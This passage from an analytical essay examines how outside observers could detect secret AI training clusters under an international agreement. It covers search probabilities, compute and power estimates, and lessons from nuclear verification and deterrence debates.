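Scher and Thiergart propose a method that might work with access to the site. Inspectors would briefly see the code for approved jobs and record how the chips behave while running them. Sensors inside the site would then raise an alarm if the chips' behavior no longer matched the recordings. The host could remove the sensors if it expelled the inspectors.

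Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verifying an international agreement depends on finding hidden capacity, because they think chips at known sites can be controlled. Inspectors could monitor each chip or, as a last resort, cut the power. An outside observer can do neither, so the known sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a largely solved problem, become the hardest part.

Using a known site is also cheaper than building a secret one. At the price in the Earthmade case, $281,000 for a server with eight H100s, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.5 billion, not including the cost of digging a tunnel or converting a factory to house them, and the host couldn't openly use them for anything else. A known site already has the chips, power and cooling. The host loses only the other work those chips could have done, and it can return them to that work afterward.

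A quarter of the estimated 81,000 H100e at Horinger would take about a year to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. China had roughly 2 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 100,000 is only about 5 percent of its total. Diverting that share could slow commercial AI services or delay a company's next model, but a chip shortage, a software problem or a rise in customers would have the same effect.

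An observer can still put an upper limit on a secret run, because the run can't use more compute than its site has. A careful observer would count every known AI site as potentially available for a secret run unless human sources or intercepted messages indicated that its chips were busy with something else. Finding more of the rival's data centers would make the estimated limit more accurate, but it wouldn't show which of them, if any, was being used in secret.

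## How large a hidden training effort could be

A secret run could use a site nobody has found, so to estimate the run's maximum size, the observer has to judge how likely such a site is and how big it could be. Most of the evidence will come from searches that found nothing. How reassuring those searches are depends on how likely each was to miss a real site and whether they would all have missed the same one.

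### Four searches that find nothing

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the host has a large hidden AI site, and looks for it in four ways. The numbers are invented.

| Search | Chance of missing a real site |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.3 |
| Chip production and import records | 0.5 |
| Electricity supply | 0.4 |
| Human sources and intercepted messages | 0.6 |

If all four find nothing, the probability that the site exists becomes

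probability after the searches = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

where p is the probability beforehand and m is the chance that all four searches miss a real site. The formula assumes that no search reports a site that isn't there.

If the searches are independent, m is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.036, and the probability falls from 20 percent to 0.9 percent. That is a large drop, given that even the best search would miss a real site three times in ten. If the searches tend to fail together and m is 0.2, the probability falls only to 4.8 percent. It can't end up higher than 7 percent, because m can't exceed 0.3, the chance that the satellite search fails.

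The starting probability matters at least as much.

| Probability before the searches | After, if independent (m = 0.036) | After, if m = 0.2 | After, if m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.2 percent | 1 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.9 percent | 4.8 percent | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.5 percent | 17 percent | 23 percent |

Two governments could agree about every search and still disagree about the result, because one trusted the host more to begin with. They have little past experience on which to base their starting estimates, since there is no public record of concealed AI data centers.

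Each result also applies only to a site of a certain size. For a 10 MW site, the four chances of a miss might be 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Even if the misses were independent, finding nothing all four times would lower the probability that such a site exists only from 20 percent to 10 percent. An observer should therefore give separate probabilities for a large hidden site and a small one.

### Why the searches fail together

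The host hides a site from every search at once. If it puts the computers in a tunnel, it will probably also bury the cable, buy the chips through shell companies and house the staff on site.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose 19.5 percent of the hidden sites a host might build are concealed well enough that all four searches would miss them. For the rest, the searches fail independently, at lower rates that keep each search's overall chance of a miss the same as in the example. Then m is almost exactly 0.2. More searches of the same kind could never bring the probability below about 4.6 percent, because they would rule out only the other sites.

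Shared leads are another cause. Analysts buy high-resolution satellite images of places that a tender or news report has already mentioned, so a site that no document mentions may never appear in one. Two estimates of the host's chip production may rest on the same consultant's figures, and two intelligence agencies may be paying the same informant. Small size has a similar effect, since a small site needs less power and cooling equipment and employs fewer people who might talk.

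Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power monitoring as independent, because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still use an unusual amount of electricity. That is reasonable if the host isn't hiding anything, but a host that disguised its building would also have good reason to generate its own power.

The most useful extra source is one that would fail for different reasons than the existing ones. A second satellite company would make almost no difference, but an informant in the office that buys the host's chips might know about the site no matter how deep it was. If that informant had a 60 percent chance of missing the site, regardless of how well the host had hidden the building, m would fall from 0.2 to 0.12 and the probability from 4.8 to 2.9 percent.

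### Estimates of what a state could hide

Published estimates depend on whether they refer to one building or a whole program. Scher and colleagues think AI data centers with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide, and that governments could locate the large ones within days or weeks. They think it would be a significant challenge to show that a country isn't running a secret project on undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 AI chips, if it had the chips. The two judgments are compatible because 100,000 chips could be spread across twenty such clusters.

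Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Their rough upper limit is the million or so chips that nobody has traced, and they give no probability for the sizes in between.

That ceiling covers the whole world, but the uncertainty about one country can be larger. Epoch AI's interval for compute smuggled into China is 1.3 million H100e wide, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000, and even perfect records of China's legal purchases and domestic production would leave that uncertainty. Three known sites, Huawei's Horinger campus, VNET's site at Ulanqab and Alibaba's at Zhangbei, together account for about 236,000 H100e, roughly 12 percent of China's estimated 2 million. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial use, but an observer can't subtract it from the compute that might be used for hidden training until someone finds it.

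Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors controlled all new chips, they would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when an agreement began. A host that has left an agreement keeps making and importing chips, so the search has to be repeated.

The most detailed attempt to estimate the size of a secret program is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A supplement called *Covert AI Projects* examines how one of them might cheat.

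The supplement estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began a year before the deal and that the United States carried out its side competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e. Both would be large clusters by 2026 standards, but the scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 500,000 is only a quarter of 1 percent.

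*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The untraced 1.5 percent is near the top of the supplement's range, so it is better read as a bad case than as the expected one.

China had about a tenth of the world's AI compute in 2026, which implies a world total of very roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The supplement's percentages would then correspond to 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. That overlaps with Koopmanschap and Barten's range, although the two groups started from different evidence. But the supplement assumes a deal in which both governments control chip factories, share customer records and send auditors, so an observer without those measures should expect a wider range with a higher upper limit.

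### The doubts about that estimate

Discovery gets more likely the longer a project runs, so the supplement's conclusion depends on how long the secret project would need. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of open questions by a member of the scenario team, gives the team's best guess for a period when AI systems do most of the research themselves. With a tenth of the compute, AI research would go about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that a leading company had before the deal. If the same relationship held that far, the project would need about 14 years, or between 6 and 22, to do what the company could have done in one.

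A yearly chance of discovery adds up quickly over such a period:

chance of staying hidden for t years = (1 − yearly chance of discovery)ᵗ

If the chance of discovery were 20 percent each year, a figure made up for illustration, a project would have an 11 percent chance of going unnoticed for ten years. Using a fuller model, the authors estimate about a 10 percent chance that a covert project would match the best human experts before 2040 without being discovered. At the same 20 percent yearly rate, a single 73-day training run would have only a 4 percent chance of being discovered while it was under way.

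Larsen writes that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. Most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving. He also asks whether a country could prevent the theft of a finished model, and how much a secret project could gain by training on a better model's answers. Stealing a model or training on its answers would let the project skip much of the work that makes it slow. A stolen model fits on a few hard drives, and copying it doesn't require a large data center.

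A hidden cluster would lose computing power as its chips aged and failed. If 5 percent of the remaining chips failed each year and the host couldn't replace them, about 60 percent of the original chips would be left after ten years.

The authors estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by the time such a project could succeed, and a roughly 10 percent chance that the project would succeed undetected. An observer working entirely from outside faces the first, much more likely case, in which the host no longer needs to hide its large data centers, only what it does with them.

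### What a hidden cluster could train

At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100e perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for five training runs the size of Grok 4's. The table gives the same estimate for other clusters, along with the power each would need with Nvidia's latest chips or Huawei's Ascend 910C.

| Hidden cluster | FLOP in one year | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's | IT power with latest Nvidia chips | IT power with Ascend 910C |
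|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 years | 8.5 MW | 21 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 73 days | 85 MW | 210 MW |
| 500,000 H100e | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 15 days | 425 MW | 1,050 MW |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 7 days | 850 MW | 2,100 MW |

These are maximum figures. Working in 16-bit numbers would halve them, and splitting the cluster over many small sites would reduce them by perhaps another quarter. Developers also test designs in smaller runs before the final one. If those tests took two-thirds of the year, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would have about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP left for the final run, still more than was used to train Grok 4.

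The advantage wouldn't last if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year. A year-long run on 100,000 H100e would match the leading run a year after Grok 4's record, but continuing for a second year would bring it to only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, when the leading run would be at 1.25 × 10²⁸. To keep up, a host would have to add more chips to its hidden site, and someone could notice each delivery.

The host's choice of chip determines what evidence it leaves. A site using Ascend chips is easier to see because it needs more power, but China makes those chips, and a delivery from a factory in Shenzhen to a tunnel in Gansu need not appear in any foreign record. About 40,000 of Nvidia's latest chips would provide 100,000 H100e with only 85 MW, but a smuggler would have to get them past manufacturers, customs officials and bank investigators. At Epoch's median estimate, the host would need to reserve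 about 15 percent of everything smuggled through 2025. An observer confident in what it knew about smuggling could therefore concentrate on looking for large Ascend sites.

At 500,000 H100e, power becomes a serious obstacle even with good chips. With 910Cs, the computers alone would draw about as much power as a large aluminum smelter, and the host would need about 105 separate sites to keep each to 10 MW of IT power. Chips available in 2029 should be more efficient, so the project in *AI 2040* would probably need less power. If Nvidia's efficiency kept improving at its usual rate, the requirement would fall from 425 MW to a little over 200 MW in three years.

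Whether a cluster of a given size matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten list the largest training run that each of four proposed agreements would allow. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two.

| Limit on a single run | H100e needed to reach it in a year | Time on 10,000 H100e | Time on 100,000 H100e |
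|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 400 | 15 days | 35 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 40,000 | 4 years | 5 months |

Forty H100s fit in one or two racks and will not show up in satellite images or grid records. An outside observer might notice a site of 40,000 H100e, particularly if it used Chinese chips and drew more than 80 MW. An observer could therefore help enforce the highest of these limits, but might miss a well-concealed site. Observation could do almost nothing to enforce the lowest limit.

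A host could also further train an existing model, including one that a competitor had released for anyone to download. The proposal by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this, which a cluster of 10,000 H100e would reach in three and a half hours.

Hiding a training run on ordinary devices is less plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the *AI 2040* team's estimate that one leading training run would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and argues that not even the Chinese government could enlist that many in secret.

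### Secret nuclear plants

Governments have spent decades looking for secret uranium enrichment plants, which, like AI training, depend on specialized equipment, electricity and a small number of experts. Three cases show how well those searches worked.

| Country | Secret work began | How outsiders learned of it | Public | 
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1982 | A defector and inspectors, after a war | 1991 |
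| Iran (Fordow) | 2007 or earlier | American, British and French intelligence | September 2009 |
| North Korea (Yongbyon) | April 2009, by its own account | North Korea showed it to American visitors | November 2010 |

Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha but had no mandate to search elsewhere. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors found more than 20, including 16 main facilities, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993).

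Part of the reason was that Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War because it used too much electricity. Western analysts were looking for centrifuges. The plant at Tarmiya had no security fence and no visible power supply. A buried cable brought electricity from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1993). 150 MW is about the IT power of 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect satellite images to show the digging when someone buries a large power supply, and satellites now take images far more often than in the 1980s. But the digging at Tarmiya did not alert analysts, because nobody thought the building it supplied needed explaining.

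Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said later that they had followed the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it on September 21, 2009, apparently after learning that the site had been discovered, and the American, British and French leaders announced it four days later. No centrifuges were running yet. Of the three cases, this is the clearest success for intelligence without access, and it took years even though Iran was among the most closely watched countries.

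North Korea expelled international inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a former fuel factory at Yongbyon, the most heavily photographed nuclear site in the country. Satellites had recorded the building's new roof, but its exterior didn't show what was inside. In 2002 the United States had accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program, but it had not located this plant. Hecker doubted that North Korea could have built it in the 19 months since expelling the inspectors without an earlier plant somewhere else.

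The comparison with secret enrichment plants is partly too pessimistic about finding hidden AI clusters, because centrifuges use much less electricity than a large cluster. Two or three thousand early centrifuges need at most a few megawatts, so Fordow and Yongbyon resemble hidden clusters of about 1,000 H100e, which satellites aren't expected to find. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs as much power as Tarmiya's substation could supply, and it also needs outdoor cooling equipment. Missing a small cluster also matters less than missing a small enrichment plant. A hall of centrifuges that draws a megawatt or so can enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about a year, whereas 1,000 H100e running for a year would do a twentieth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

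In other ways, AI training is harder to detect than enrichment. Anyone who sees inside a centrifuge hall has reason to be suspicious, but a hall full of AI chips could belong to a cloud company. Enrichment plants have to run for months or years to produce enough material for a weapon, while a training run on 100,000 H100e could finish in ten weeks. The Yongbyon hall became public after 19 months, and Iraq's program after nine years. All three cases eventually came to light, so they are weak evidence of how often a government succeeds in hiding something for good.

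### Whether rivals could see enough to deter each other

An influential proposal assumes that states can watch each other's AI projects well enough to threaten them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centers. They think the leading AI powers are already roughly in this position because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

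Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes the assumption that rivals would know when to act. An observer can count chips and data centers, but these are only indirect signs of a model's capability. DeepSeek's success with fewer chips than its American competitors surprised many people who had been watching hardware. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that states would see enough of each other's progress, and add that nobody has defined the point at which sabotage would be justified. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information.

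He is right about the principle. A host that compares the gain from a secret project with the loss if a rival finds and punishes it should give up the idea when

chance of discovery > gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If the loss would be four times the gain, a 20 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a government. If they are equal, it takes 50 percent. The four searches in the earlier example have a combined 80 percent chance of discovery, even when they tend to fail together. But the argument for deterrence is weakest in the case that most worries its supporters, where a government believes superintelligence would give it lasting power over its rivals. Such a government might value the gain at 20 times the loss, and then no chance of discovery below 95 percent would deter it.

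The rival making the threat needs more certainty than the host does. Suppose satellite analysts would detect a real hidden site 70 percent of the time and wrongly report one 10 percent of the time. If the starting probability of a hidden site is 20 percent, a report raises it to 64 percent. A government might increase its spying or impose sanctions on that basis, but bombing the building would require more certainty, because there is still a 36 percent chance that it is something else, such as a cold store. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but don't specify a response.

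*AI 2040* recommends a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centers. Under that regime, an observer who was sure that a rival had a secret project, but didn't know where it was, could threaten the rival's known sites instead. An estimate of the rival's total chips would then be more useful than the location of any one site. Carrying out the threat would mean attacking facilities that hospitals and banks may depend on, based on an estimate that can be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips.

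Even with better estimates, an observer could have too little time to respond. A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100e could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. An observer that first learned of the cluster when its chips were running would have that long to confirm the report, consult its allies and decide what to do, whereas the three governments had years at Fordow.

### How much doubt a government can accept

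The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1963, when they argued over inspections for a nuclear test ban. The Soviets offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven, down from an earlier request for 20. Neither three nor seven visits would have let inspectors check every unexplained tremor.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Soviet territory produced 50 tremors a year that seismographs couldn't identify, and that five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test in three visits, 55 percent in seven and 93 percent in 20. If only one of the 50 were a test, they would have a 6 percent chance of finding it in three visits and 14 percent in seven. (Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.) Either three or seven inspections would therefore have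 left a good chance of missing a single test, and the difference mattered mainly for catching a series.

The governments left underground tests out of the treaty. In his address on the treaty in July 1963, President Kennedy conceded that secret violations were possible, but argued that the gains would be slight compared with the cost and the risk of discovery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improved its detection. These safeguards made doubt about violations tolerable because they protected the country if it was wrong. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

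In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a size large enough for seismographs abroad to detect. But seismic estimates of a test's size could be wrong by about a factor of two, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Part of the problem was that American formulas overestimated Soviet explosions, because shock waves pass more easily through the rock under the Soviet test site than under Nevada. In 1988 each side let the other measure a test at close range, which gave them a better basis for comparison.

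Estimates of a data center's compute have similar errors. The published interval for Horinger runs from about half the estimate to about twice it. If an agreement capped sites at 100,000 H100e and an outside observer estimated one at 150,000, the true figure could easily be below the cap. The observer would have to complain only about estimates well above the cap, and the host could use that margin to exceed it.

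Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate during the 1988 hearings on the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Under this standard, a few hidden missiles could go undetected.

For AI, the disagreement is over what counts as significant. If power depends on total compute, missing a hidden 100,000 H100e matters little, since that is about half a percent of what the world had at the end of 2025. If a single run past some threshold could produce a dangerous system, the same cluster matters a great deal, and so would a much smaller one if the threshold were low. The nuclear test treaties of 1963 and 1974 prohibited only what outsiders could check, which for AI would mean something like the 10²⁷ FLOP limit rather than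 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a limit is hard to hold to because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, so the limit has to come down over time to cover the same danger. Meanwhile, better chips and distributed training let the same compute fit into smaller sites.
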